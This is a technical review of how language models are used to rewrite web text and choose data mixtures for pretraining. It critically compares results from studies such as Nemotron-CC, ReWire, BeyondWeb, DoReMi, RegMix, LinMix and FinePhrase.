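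The threefold speed-up doesn't count the time spent rewriting. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to produce 85 billion tokens. They put one training run at about 6,000 hours, although the training speed they quote implies nearly 11,000. Rewriting therefore took between two and four times as long as training the model. They argue that developers can reuse the text, and that with larger models a single run would save more time than the rewriting took. They estimate that a model with 13 billion parameters takes 30,000 hours to train, so training would have to be about six times faster to save 25,000 hours.

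### Different prompts for good and bad pages

Developers rewrite badly written pages to clean them up, and may rewrite well-written pages to get several versions instead of repeating the same text word for word. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) did both in *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus for Nvidia. They sorted Common Crawl into five quality levels and used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the top and bottom levels. They left the middle levels alone for lack of time and compute.

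For the bottom level, they used WRAP's Wikipedia prompt, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. For the top level, they added four prompts, which asked for varied questions and answers, a concise version of the passage, its knowledge without the filler, and a list of its key facts. They got 1.5 trillion tokens of new text from 451 billion tokens of good pages. The finished corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic.

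Su and colleagues tested each treatment by training models of 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Replacing the bad pages with rewritten versions raised the average over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They think rewriting may have introduced false information, and they did not check the rewritten text for accuracy. The baseline model was trained on each good page eight times, and replacing four of those eight copies with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

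The paper's main result is a much larger gain of 5.6 points on MMLU over the DCLM corpus. But that comparison uses a high-quality subset of the new corpus, which also differs from DCLM in text extraction, filtering and deduplication. The direct tests of rewriting support an average gain of about 1 to 1.5 points.

Su and colleagues also hope for compounding gains, and describe their aim as a "learned flywheel". Their experiments cover only one turn of it.

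### Recycling discarded pages

*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReWire, a method for reusing pages that strict filters throw away. It gives the rewriter far more freedom than WRAP does. The prompt presents the web page as an AI assistant's rough draft and tells Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to work out the draft's purpose, plan how an expert would do it better, and write an improved version that is no shorter. A fastText classifier, trained much like DCLM's, then keeps the best tenth of the results. About 82 percent of the documents it keeps are rewrites of pages that the ordinary filter would have discarded.

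Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with a limited pool of web text. The best tenth of the pool covered only a quarter of the training run, so the baseline model saw each of those pages about four times. They then added an equal amount of rewritten text. The scores below use DCLM's scale, and the last column shows the result of doubling the pool of web text instead of adding rewritten text.

| Model size | Training tokens | Best web pages | With rewritten pages | Twice the web pool |
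|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.8 billion | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 55.9 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 138 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

In all three cases, rewriting helped more than doubling the supply of web text did. The gain grew with model size, from 1.0 to 1.3 to 2.5 points, but there are only three sizes to compare, and the middle result took some tuning of the mix. With equal parts of web and rewritten text, the 3-billion-parameter model gained just 0.2 points, and it reached 37.5 only with a split of 60 to 40. Rewritten text alone did worse than the best web pages at both sizes where Nguyen and colleagues tried it.

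This method sometimes writes new text instead of rewriting the page. In one of the paper's samples, the source is a spam page of random words mixed with search phrases about inserting an Excel sheet into OneNote, a note-taking program. Llama turned it into a tidy guide to three ways of inserting the sheet. None of those instructions were on the page, so Llama was in effect writing a textbook passage with the spam as its prompt. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the rewriter's knowledge. Its gains may therefore come more from distillation than WRAP's do, which makes the results a poor guide to what a developer could achieve with a rewriter no stronger than the successor.

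Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. At the reported speed, generating the 400 billion tokens took about 350,000 H100 hours. The longest training run in the same study would take fewer than 8,000, by the estimate in DataComp-LM. Editing the page is a more cautious approach that takes less compute. *RePro* (2025), a later study of recycling web text, describes one such method, ProX. Llama-3-70B writes small editing programs for sample passages, and a model of only 0.3 billion parameters learns from these to edit the rest.

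The clearest sign that poor pages, once rewritten, can substitute for good ones comes from work on German. *From Data to Device*, by Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, describes ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters that is small enough for a phone. The team graded German web pages from 0 to 5 with a classifier modelled on FineWeb-Edu's and kept those that scored at least 2. They then took 84 billion tokens of pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 and had Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, rewrite each page as an expert's textbook, a children's textbook or a blog post, chosen at random.

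In the test, each model trained on 20 billion tokens from a single group of pages. The model trained only on rewritten pages did about as well on German benchmarks as models trained on original pages with scores of at least 2 or at least 3, and clearly better than models trained on less selective sets of originals. No model was trained on the same near-miss pages before rewriting, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown. The runs were also too short to run out of good pages. Still, Gold and colleagues got 73 billion tokens of rewritten pages that match the good originals, which is a substantial addition for a language with less good text than English.

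### BeyondWeb

DatologyAI's own method, BeyondWeb, rewrites good pages in many ways. It changes their format (into questions and answers, for example), makes the tone more like a teacher's, and reorganises the content to pack in more information. The company compared it with earlier methods by training models on 60 percent ordinary web text from RedPajama, an open corpus with little filtering, and 40 percent synthetic text. It trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and the other two on 180 billion each. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

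| Synthetic text | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| WRAP, questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC, from good pages | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The largest model needed 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb to match training on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold speed-up. The speed-up over the Nemotron-CC text was 2.7-fold. Both figures cover only the successor's training and exclude the compute used to generate the text.

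These are the largest gains reported for rewriting in a general corpus among the methods described here, and they come from a company describing its own product. The comparison also favours BeyondWeb in some ways. Its source pages were a high-quality selection from DCLM, whereas the WRAP text came from unselected RedPajama pages. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model must have trained on it about fifteen times.

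The company's smaller experiments help show how much the source pages matter. They used the same design as the comparison with summaries, with good web text supplying half of the 20 billion tokens. The model averaged 45.6 when the other half was unselected web pages and 48.6 when it was rewritten versions of such pages. Rewritten versions of the good pages raised the average to 49.2, even though the model was already training on the originals. So rewriting added 3 points, and better source pages added only 0.6 more. BeyondWeb scored 50.4.

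A model trained on 20 billion tokens of good web text with no repeats averaged just 46.2. At this scale, rewriting 10 billion tokens therefore helped more than finding another 10 billion of the same quality. Nguyen and colleagues found the same with a different method and different tests, which makes the claim easier to believe. But in both studies the rewriter had trained on far more text than the successor did. DatologyAI raises this problem in discussing a related test, where a model continued web pages in their original style and may have added knowledge of its own.

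### How much rewritten text to use

Most of these teams chose the share of synthetic text by judgment or from a few trials. Kang and colleagues, at Meta and Virginia Tech, studied it systematically by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used unfiltered Common Crawl as the natural text and had Mistral-7B produce three kinds of synthetic text from it: Wikipedia-style articles, questions and answers, and textbooks. They measured loss on text from 14 fields of the Pile and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

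Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on the raw web, and those trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. But at the larger data budgets, a model trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as the raw-web model with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook the raw web only after about 20 billion tokens, and one with two-thirds did not overtake it.

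To find the best share for each kind of text, they trained about 400 of the models on ten different proportions. For Wikipedia-style text, the best share was consistently about 30 percent, which generally beat the equal parts that Maini and colleagues had used. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 percent in the smallest runs towards 30 percent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale.

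Kang and colleagues then fitted curves to predict results at larger scales. For models of 1 billion parameters they used

L(D) = B / D^β + E

Here L is the loss and D the number of training tokens. B and β describe how quickly more data lowers the loss, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A matching formula covers model size, A / N^α + E, with N the number of parameters. The joint version adds the two effects together:

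L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

They fitted the data curve on runs of up to 100 billion tokens and used it to predict the loss at 200 billion, with an average error of 0.41 percent. They also predicted the loss of 3-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, with an error of 0.30 percent. In the joint fit, the raw web had the highest E, and the mixture with one-third Wikipedia-style text had the lowest. The curves for model size, however, suggested that a high share of synthetic text hurts larger models more, and that a large model trained only on rewritten pages would do worse than one trained on the raw web.

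The formula also helps to explain why the speed-up is so big. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two datasets have the same B and a β of 0.3, but that E, the floor on the loss, is 0.1 lower for the mixture. When the raw-web model is 0.5 above its floor, it needs about twice as many tokens to match a model trained on the same amount of the mixture. After 21 times as much training it is 0.2 above its floor and needs ten times as many tokens, although the difference in loss is still 0.1. A large speed-up can therefore reflect a modest difference in loss. Any forecast also depends heavily on the estimates of E, especially at the 8 trillion tokens to which Kang and colleagues extend their curves, 40 times their longest run.

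The baseline also makes the speed-up look larger than most developers should expect, because few would train on unfiltered Common Crawl. A filter could do some of what rewriting does there, such as removing menus, spam and broken sentences, so the gain over filtered text is probably smaller. Raw Common Crawl was closer to the test sets in the frequency of individual tokens than the rewritten text was, so resemblance to the test material doesn't by itself explain the rewritten text's advantage.

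The speed-up shrinks further when the rewriter's compute is included. A 7-billion-parameter rewriter needs about 14 billion operations to process an input token and another 14 billion to generate an output token, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion per token. If a third of the text is rewritten and each rewritten token is used only once, the total per training token rises from 6 billion to about 15 billion operations. This reduces a fivefold to tenfold speed-up to twofold to fourfold. For a successor with 70 billion parameters, the same rewriting would add only about 2 percent to the training compute. The actual overhead would be somewhat higher because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but it still shrinks relative to training as the successor grows.

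Models trained only on rewritten text often do well on benchmarks, but the results are weaker when measured by loss. Kang and colleagues found no advantage in loss over the raw web, and Maini and colleagues found that dropping the original pages made predictions much worse in several fields. On the eight tests of general understanding in the WRAP experiments, however, models trained only on questions and answers scored the same as models trained on a mixture that included original pages. Models trained on ELMOD's rewritten pages also matched those trained on good originals. Rewriting seems to teach a model what benchmarks test, while the original pages teach it the full range of ways people write.

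### Rewritten text in released models

Developers now use rewriting well beyond small experiments. DatologyAI lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers report substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it. The list gives no amounts, and DatologyAI benefits if the method is popular. DatologyAI's own rewritten text, BeyondWeb, was one part of the process that produced a 7-trillion-token corpus for Arcee AI's AFM-4.5B.

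The reported amounts of rewritten text vary widely. K2-V2 had 950 billion words of questions and answers, whereas one pass over ELMOD's 73 billion rewritten tokens would make up less than 2 percent of the 4 trillion it trained on. Developers often save their best text for the last stage of training, where Gold and colleagues credit the combination of filtering and rewriting with better results.

Nvidia's test at full scale is the most informative. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from a weighted version of their corpus. They compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size and was trained on as many tokens. The new model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Llama scored 65.3. Both models averaged 64.1 on the other nine benchmarks.

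## How do models help choose the mixture of data?

After filtering and rewriting the data, a developer has to decide what share of the training text should come from each source. The mixture is the list of these shares, or weights, which sum to one. The developer wants the mixture on which a large model will do best, but can't test every possible mixture. With 17 sources and weights in steps of 5 percent, there are about 7.3 billion mixtures, and testing each one would take a full training run.

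The mixture of data affects how well a model performs. For *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 64 models of 1 billion parameters on different mixtures of the Pile, with 25 billion tokens each. Their average scores on 13 benchmarks ranged from 43.7 to 47.9 percent. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the worst model scored 18.9 percent and the best 33.5 percent. Developers use proxy models to avoid paying for runs like these.

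### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the weights by training two small models, each with 280 million parameters. They first trained a reference model on the sources' default proportions. Its loss on a source indicates how well a model of that size can learn to predict the text. They then trained a proxy model and compared it with the reference as training went on. Each batch of text contained roughly equal numbers of examples from every source. The excess loss of source i is

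λ_i = average over the batch's tokens from source i of max(proxy loss − reference loss, 0)

A high excess loss means the source is learnable but the proxy hasn't learned it yet. Nearly random text has a high loss under both models, so its excess stays low. Very easy text also has a low excess, because the proxy soon learns it.

After each batch, the algorithm raises the weights of sources with a high excess loss:

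new α_i = (1 − c) × α_i e^(ηλ_i) / Σ_j α_j e^(ηλ_j) + c / k

Here α_i is the weight of source i, η is the step size (Xie and colleagues used 1), and the sum runs over all k sources so the weights still add to one. The small constant c, 0.001 in their runs, keeps every weight above zero. If two sources start at 0.5 each and have excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, their new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The proxy's next training step counts errors on the first source more heavily, which should shrink the excess loss there.

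The weights change during training, so the final mixture is their average over all steps. The large model then trains as usual on text sampled in those proportions.

With this mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 6.5 points higher on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than one trained on the Pile's default mixture. It matched the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Training the two small models took 8 percent of the compute of the full run, so the compute multiplier is about 2.2 with them included. Loss was lower on all 22 sources, even those whose weights DoReMi had cut. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and nearly random sources need few examples, and that training on the other sources also improves predictions on these.

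But the Pile's default weights were fairly easy to beat. Its makers had set them by rule of thumb and given 21 percent of the mixture to papers from arXiv and PubMed Central. DoReMi cut their share to under 1 percent and raised the Common Crawl section from 11 to 61 percent. On a second dataset with only eight sources, DoReMi's first mixture did about as well as equal weights.

On that second dataset, they also ran the method as a loop, using each round's weights to train the next round's reference model. The second round's mixture matched one that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. The third round left the weights unchanged to two decimal places, so the loop stopped improving after two rounds.

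### RegMix

RegMix replaces DoReMi's long proxy run with hundreds of very short ones. It assumes that if one mixture beats another for a tiny model trained briefly, it will also do so for a large model trained for much longer. The losses will differ between the two models, but a developer only needs to know which mixture is best.

Suppose there are two sources, web pages and books, and w is the share of web pages. (The numbers are invented.) Three small models trained with w at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have validation losses of 4.15, 3.94 and 3.91. Regression means fitting a formula to such results so that it can predict the loss of mixtures nobody has tried. The best straight line here is

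loss = 4.2 − 0.4w

It predicts a loss of 3.8 for web pages alone, and any sloping line will recommend putting everything into one source. A curve can show diminishing returns:

loss = 4.39 − 1.4w + w²

This curve passes through all three results. It predicts 3.99 for web pages alone and reaches its minimum of 3.90 at w = 0.7. The developer would therefore train the large model on 70 percent web pages and 30 percent books.

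Liu and colleagues did this with 17 sources from the Pile. They trained 512 models of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens each, using random mixtures that ranged from nearly even to dominated by one source. Their regression combined many small decision trees, which can capture interactions between sources. It can predict the loss of a million mixtures in under ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss to get the final mixture.

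The predicted ranking of 64 mixtures had a 0.97 correlation with the actual ranking of billion-parameter models trained on them. The 512 small runs together took about 2 percent of the compute of one of those larger models, and about a tenth of what DoReMi would have taken. Many short runs also worked better than fewer long ones, since 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

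On 14 benchmarks, RegMix's mixture averaged 47.3, DoReMi's 46.8 and the Pile's default 45.1. The comparison is a little unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues rescaled its published weights for 22 sources to fit the 17 still available. A model trained only on the Pile's Common Crawl section also scored 46.8, so using web pages alone achieved about three-quarters of RegMix's gain over the default.

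### Dividing the web into sources

The Pile is already divided into sources, but Common Crawl isn't, so developers have to sort its web pages into groups before they can choose a mixture. Some use language models to do this.

In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an embedding model to sort documents into 1,000 clusters by similarity of content. They had Nemotron-340B, a large Nvidia model, grade 1 million texts for overall quality, educational value, informational value and advertising. They then trained small classifiers on these grades and used them to remove poor clusters, which left 240. They merged these into about 20 larger clusters (the paper gives both 16 and 21).

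They then searched for a mixture in three rounds. In the first, they tested 64 random mixtures on proxy models of 350 million parameters and fitted a regression to the results. They tested 32 mixtures with high predicted performance in the second round and 16 more in the third, refitting the regression each time. This method concentrates the trials near the best mixtures, whereas RegMix spreads them over the whole range.

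A 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 10 trillion tokens was trained on another 40 billion in the chosen proportions. It averaged 60.4 percent on six benchmarks with CLIMB's mixture, compared with 59.4 with RegMix's, 59.2 with DoReMi's and 57.9 with random selection. CLIMB's search had used validation questions from three of the benchmarks, which may have helped, but scores on the other three also rose. Diao and colleagues found that a mixture concentrated on a few clusters worked better at this late stage of training, while a model trained from scratch needed a more even mixture.

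*Organize the Web* (2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which uses named categories instead. It gives each page a topic, such as science or politics, and a format, such as news or academic writing. A large language model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers learned to label the rest. The labels describe pages but don't rate them, so developers still need experiments to learn how much of each category to use. They can combine the resulting mixture with a quality filter that picks the better pages within each category. A filter that favours educational pages also changes the balance of topics, and setting the mixture helps to correct this.

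In both projects, the language model's judgments affect which mixtures the search can consider. CLIMB used Nemotron's grades to remove three-quarters of its clusters before training any proxy models on them, then used proxy runs to set the proportions of the rest.

### Why the best mixture changes with model size

RegMix's high correlation comes from tests on random mixtures, many of them plainly bad, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. A method could rank such mixtures well and still miss the best one for a much larger model. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which mixtures tuned on small models did not reliably suit larger ones.

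They trained models of several sizes on a mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. Going from the small to the largest model reduced the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as going from the small to the medium one. For knowledge the ratio was 4.3. Knowledge therefore kept benefiting from extra size after mathematics had begun to level off. Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training divides it among kinds of text, in proportions that change as the model grows. From this they derived a formula for the loss:

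L = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^(a_i) × M^(b_i))

M is the size of the model, and s_i is the share of the mixture that exercises ability i. C, K_i, a_i and b_i are constants fitted to experiments. If b_i were the same for every ability, a larger M would shrink all the terms by the same factor and leave the best mixture unchanged. When the b_i differ, the abilities that improve more slowly with size make up more of the remaining loss as M grows, so the best mixture shifts towards them.

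Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model does best on equal parts of mathematics and knowledge. Let a_i be 1 for both, and b_i be 0.3 for mathematics and 0.1 for knowledge. For a model 100 times larger, the best share of knowledge rises to 61 percent. Under the fitted law, the best mixture also shifts toward knowledge and away from mathematics and code as models grow.

The team fitted the law on models of up to 7 billion parameters and tested it on one with 55 billion. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token (1.2 billion in the largest). The test covered mid-training, a late stage that uses selected text. A mixture that people chose by trying many recipes on the large model averaged 49.6 percent on seven benchmarks. One tuned on small models and transferred unchanged averaged 51.4, and the new law's mixture averaged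 53.2. The unchanged mixture therefore still helped the larger model, but only half as much as the new law's mixture did. Finding the better mixture took less compute than one full training pass on the large model, but far more than the few percent that RegMix used.

### Getting more from each proxy run

When the web is divided into hundreds of groups, the proxy runs take a lot of compute. The search may also give a valuable small group a larger share of the mixture than its text can fill. The large model would then have to repeat that text, which helps less after a few passes.

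*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) deals with both. Like some earlier methods, it caps each group's weight so that the large model never reads the same text twice. In one experiment, the corpus had 200 billion tokens and the training budget was 32 billion, so no group's share of the mixture could exceed 6.25 times its share of the corpus. A group with 2 percent of the corpus, or 4 billion tokens, could make up at most 12.5 percent of the mixture.

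LinMix's main novelty is how it chooses trial mixtures. RegMix draws them at random around the natural proportions. With hundreds of groups and a cap on each, nearly all the acceptable draws are close to those proportions, so the proxies train on much the same text and the regression has little variation to fit. LinMix puts the groups in random order and fills each one to its cap until the mixture is full. A second run uses the reverse order. In each run, every group is either at its cap or absent, except for at most one that is partly filled, so each group's effect is much easier to detect.

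A simple linear regression then estimates how much each group helps. In the web-and-books example, fitting a straight line led to a mixture with only one source, but the caps prevent that here. The basic method adds data from the most helpful group up to its cap, then from the next, until the mixture is full.

Baniecki and colleagues tested this on WebOrganizer's pages, first with 24 topics and then with 288 combinations of topic and format. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, using a separate mixture for each benchmark. OLMix is another recent regression method. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

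| Mixture | ARC, 24 groups | ARC, 288 groups | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| OLMix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

LinMix's lead is small with 24 groups and large with 288, where the older sampling method gives the regression too little information. The team also trained 4-billion-parameter models on 80 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code. With mixtures tuned for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, LinMix scored 33.7 percent and OLMix 29.4. RegMix scored 13.5, compared with 21.4 for the natural proportions, so a mixture chosen by experiment can perform worse than the data's original mix.

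These scores come from one training run per mixture. Choosing mixtures by them also favours narrow specialisation. When LinMix mixed 24 topics for HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, it filled four to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A language model asked to pick good training data would be unlikely to suggest adult content.

The proxies also still take a lot of compute to train. By the compute rule, the 1,024 proxies for the 288 groups took almost four times as much compute as the billion-parameter model they were meant to help. Half of them would have given a better fit than the older sampling method did with all 1,024, but Baniecki and colleagues still name the compute required as a main limitation. This limitation matters less to the largest developers, since the same set of proxies would add about 0.002 percent to the compute used to train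 the largest Llama 3 model.

### A network that adjusts the mixture during training

The methods described so far choose one mixture and keep it throughout training. In *Data Mixing Agent*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to change the mixture while a model trains. They applied it to continued training, where a developer trains a finished general model further on a specialty such as mathematics. The model can lose its general abilities in the process, so the developer has to mix in some of the original training text.

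Despite its name, the agent is a network of 2.1 million parameters, not a language model. It takes as input the mixtures used so far and the model's test results after each, and outputs the next mixture. Yang and colleagues first generated 384 random sequences of mixtures, trained a small proxy model on each, and tested the proxy at every step on general and mathematical questions. They then trained the agent on these records by reinforcement learning, which teaches a network to favour choices that led to good results.

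The agent was tested on a 3-billion-parameter model that averaged 52.8 percent on eight general benchmarks and 8.9 percent on four mathematical ones. Further training on mathematics alone raised the mathematical average to 32.8 but cut the general one to 41.4. RegMix's fixed mixture gave 29.3 in mathematics and 51.4 on the general benchmarks, while the agent's mixture gave 33.0 and 54.0. The agent raised the share of mathematics quickly in the middle of training and brought back some general text at the end. It also favoured science, health and social topics, similar to those that *Organize the Web* had found useful for MMLU.

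The same agent worked without retraining on models that had learned from other corpora, though it beat RegMix there by less than 2 points. It also beat RegMix by 1.5 points when the specialty was code. This makes it the only method here that reuses what it learned from one training run in the next. The proxy runs it learned from took about 2,000 GPU hours, slightly more than training the 3-billion-parameter model with the agent. Training the agent itself took under ten minutes. Yang and colleagues have not tested it on pretraining from scratch.

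### Better proxies or more experiments?

Mixing can produce compounding gains only if each model helps choose a better mixture for its successor. More capable proxies don't seem to achieve this. Xie and colleagues tried DoReMi with proxies of four sizes and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting mixture. With the Pile's default weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss across the Pile's sources was 1.64. Proxies of 70, 150 and 280 million parameters reduced it to 1.53, 1.52 and 1.40, but a proxy of 1 billion parameters reduced it only to 1.54. They suspect that their algorithm trains large proxies badly, in which case a better algorithm might restore the trend.

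In CLIMB's experiments, increasing the size of the proxy models from 62 million to 350 million parameters raised the final score from 60.1 to 60.4. Doubling the number of trials raised it to 61.1. These differences are small and may partly be noise, but they are consistent with RegMix's success using proxies of 1 million parameters, which are far too small to grade or rewrite a page. Progress in mixing has come mostly from running more trials and designing them better, which depends on the developer's compute and statistics. Developers also have to measure again for each larger model, because the best mixture weights change with model size.

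A more capable predecessor could contribute more by acting as an agent that designs whole data recipes, or by sorting pages into more useful groups. The evidence on sorting is mixed. Diao and colleagues varied the number of clusters at both stages, and the final score stayed between 59.9 and 60.6. In the LinMix experiments, going from 24 groups to 288 and using more and larger proxy models raised the HellaSwag score by 4.7 points, but the ARC score by only 0.1.

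## Does a more capable model prepare better data?

Large proxy models seem to choose mixtures no better than small ones do, but grading and rewriting pages depend much more on what a model understands, so better models should be most likely to make better data in these tasks. If a model with 27 billion parameters rewrote the web no more usefully than one with 1 billion, a developer who replaced an old rewriter with its much-improved successor would get text of the same value. Rewriting would still provide a one-time gain, but each new generation of models would add little to it.

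Researchers usually test whether a more capable model prepares better data by giving small and large models from one family the same task. Size is a rough measure of capability, since each new generation of models also differs in its training. But models in one family have the same developer and usually similar designs and training data, so most of the difference between them comes from size.

### The FinePhrase experiments

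*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments used to design FinePhrase, an open Hugging Face dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. The experiments varied the rewriter, the prompt and the source pages separately.

In the standard setup, a successor with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens. Half the tokens came from original web pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave one of its top two grades, and half came from rewritten versions of such pages. The team tested each successor on 12 benchmarks in six categories, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, and averaged the category scores. The scores are low and can't be compared with the percentages in other studies. A successor trained on the DCLM corpus scored 13.77, and one trained only on the top-graded FineWeb pages scored 11.82.

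The rewriters were Google's Gemma 3 models in five sizes, prompted to turn each page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. The columns below give the rewriter's size, and the rows give the successor's size.

| Successor | 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
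| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was clearly worse than the next smallest for every successor. Above 1 billion parameters, larger rewriters were not consistently better, and the one with 27 billion never beat the one with 1 billion. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that a rewriter needs about 1 billion parameters and that using one with 12 or 27 billion isn't worth the compute.

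The differences among the four larger rewriters are small. In a separate set of 72 runs with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points. The grid also has irregularities, such as the dip of more than a point for the 4-billion-parameter rewriter in the third row. Larger successors may benefit more from larger rewriters. The 27-billion-parameter rewriter trailed the 1-billion-parameter one by 0.64 points with the smallest successor, then by 0.55, 0.25 and 0.16 as the successors grew. This pattern could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to extend the result to successors a hundred times larger.

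The average also combines two opposite trends. With the 1.2-billion-parameter successor, the score on SQuAD v2, a test of questions about a short passage, fell from 53.8 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 42.1 with the 27-billion-parameter one. The score on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, rose with each larger rewriter, from 10.6 to 12.4, 13.5, 14.0 and 14.3. Without SQuAD v2, the 4-billion-parameter rewriter has the highest average and the 27-billion-parameter one leads the 1-billion-parameter one by about half a point, so the apparent peak at 1 billion depends on a single benchmark. In mathematics, the subject of the prompt, larger rewriters did make somewhat better data.

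The choice of prompt may also have favoured the small rewriter. The team used the prompt that had done best in preliminary trials, and its default rewriter had 1 billion parameters. In a second model family, SmolLM2, with a prompt that asked for a tutorial, scores rose from 12.69 with 135 million parameters to 14.45 with 360 million and 15.88 with 1.7 billion, the largest size available.

### Prompts and original text matter more

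The prompt mattered much more than the rewriter's size. Niklaus and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Gemma twelve prompts, eight from earlier work and four of their own. The scores ranged from 11.81 to 15.31, a spread of 3.5 points, compared with 0.6 among the four larger rewriters. Only five prompts beat the DCLM corpus: those for word problems (15.31), a table with a question about it (14.83), varied questions and answers (14.58), a list of frequently asked questions (14.45) and a tutorial (14.30). Prompts for summaries, Wikipedia-style prose or lists of facts scored between 13.0 and 13.2.

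Some of this advantage comes from practice with the test format. The best prompts mostly produce questions with answers, and the biggest gains are on SQuAD v2. On HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, all four of the team's own formats did worse than DCLM. The team warns against mistaking data that merely resembles a benchmark for good training data.

The original text in the mix also mattered more than the rewriter's size. Without it, the score fell from 14.45 to 13.12 for the frequently asked questions and from 14.30 to 12.32 for the tutorials, but by only 0.11 points for the word problems. When the rewriter worked from the lowest-graded pages, the successor scored 9.63 if the original half of its training text was equally low-graded and 12.99 if it was top-graded. Training on top-graded pages alone gave 11.82, so adding rewritten versions of bad pages helped.

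By this measure, successors trained with SmolLM2 as the rewriter did best, on average over the four new formats, when 60 to 80 percent of the tokens were rewritten. Kang and colleagues had found that about 30 percent was best, but they measured loss on ordinary text, where training on tables and word problems helps less.

Two of the twelve prompts did better with a larger rewriter. One was the elaborate prompt from ReWire, the method in which a model plans and writes an improved version of a poor page. Its score rose from 13.29 with 270 million parameters to 13.73 with 1 billion and 14.58 with 4 billion, then fell to 14.33 and 14.24 with the two largest rewriters. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the prompt's many steps require a more capable rewriter. The other prompt asks the model to continue the page. On top-graded pages, its score rose from 13.73 with 1 billion parameters to 14.79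 with 12 billion, but on the lowest-graded pages it did not improve.

Both prompts let the rewriter add material of its own, whereas it can make a summary or a table from the page alone. That may be why capability mattered more with them. If so, the larger rewriters helped partly through distillation.

### Template collapse

Scores varied more among rewriters of similar size from different families than among Gemma models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over the four new prompts, SmolLM2 scored 16.55, Falcon 3 15.54, and four other families between 14.49 and 14.87. Alibaba's Qwen 3 came last, although it followed instructions best. Size can't explain the gap between SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, since both rewriters had 1.7 billion parameters.

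Niklaus and colleagues read 1,000 word problems each from Qwen and SmolLM2. All of Qwen's texts had a problem and a solution, while 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen's texts opened with the same wording, while no opening appeared more than three times in SmolLM2's. In a larger sample of 10,000, three-quarters of Qwen's texts began with the same ten characters, and Qwen used only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. The team calls this "template collapse". If a rewriter follows its instructions too uniformly, a successor soon learns to predict the text and gains little from further training on it.

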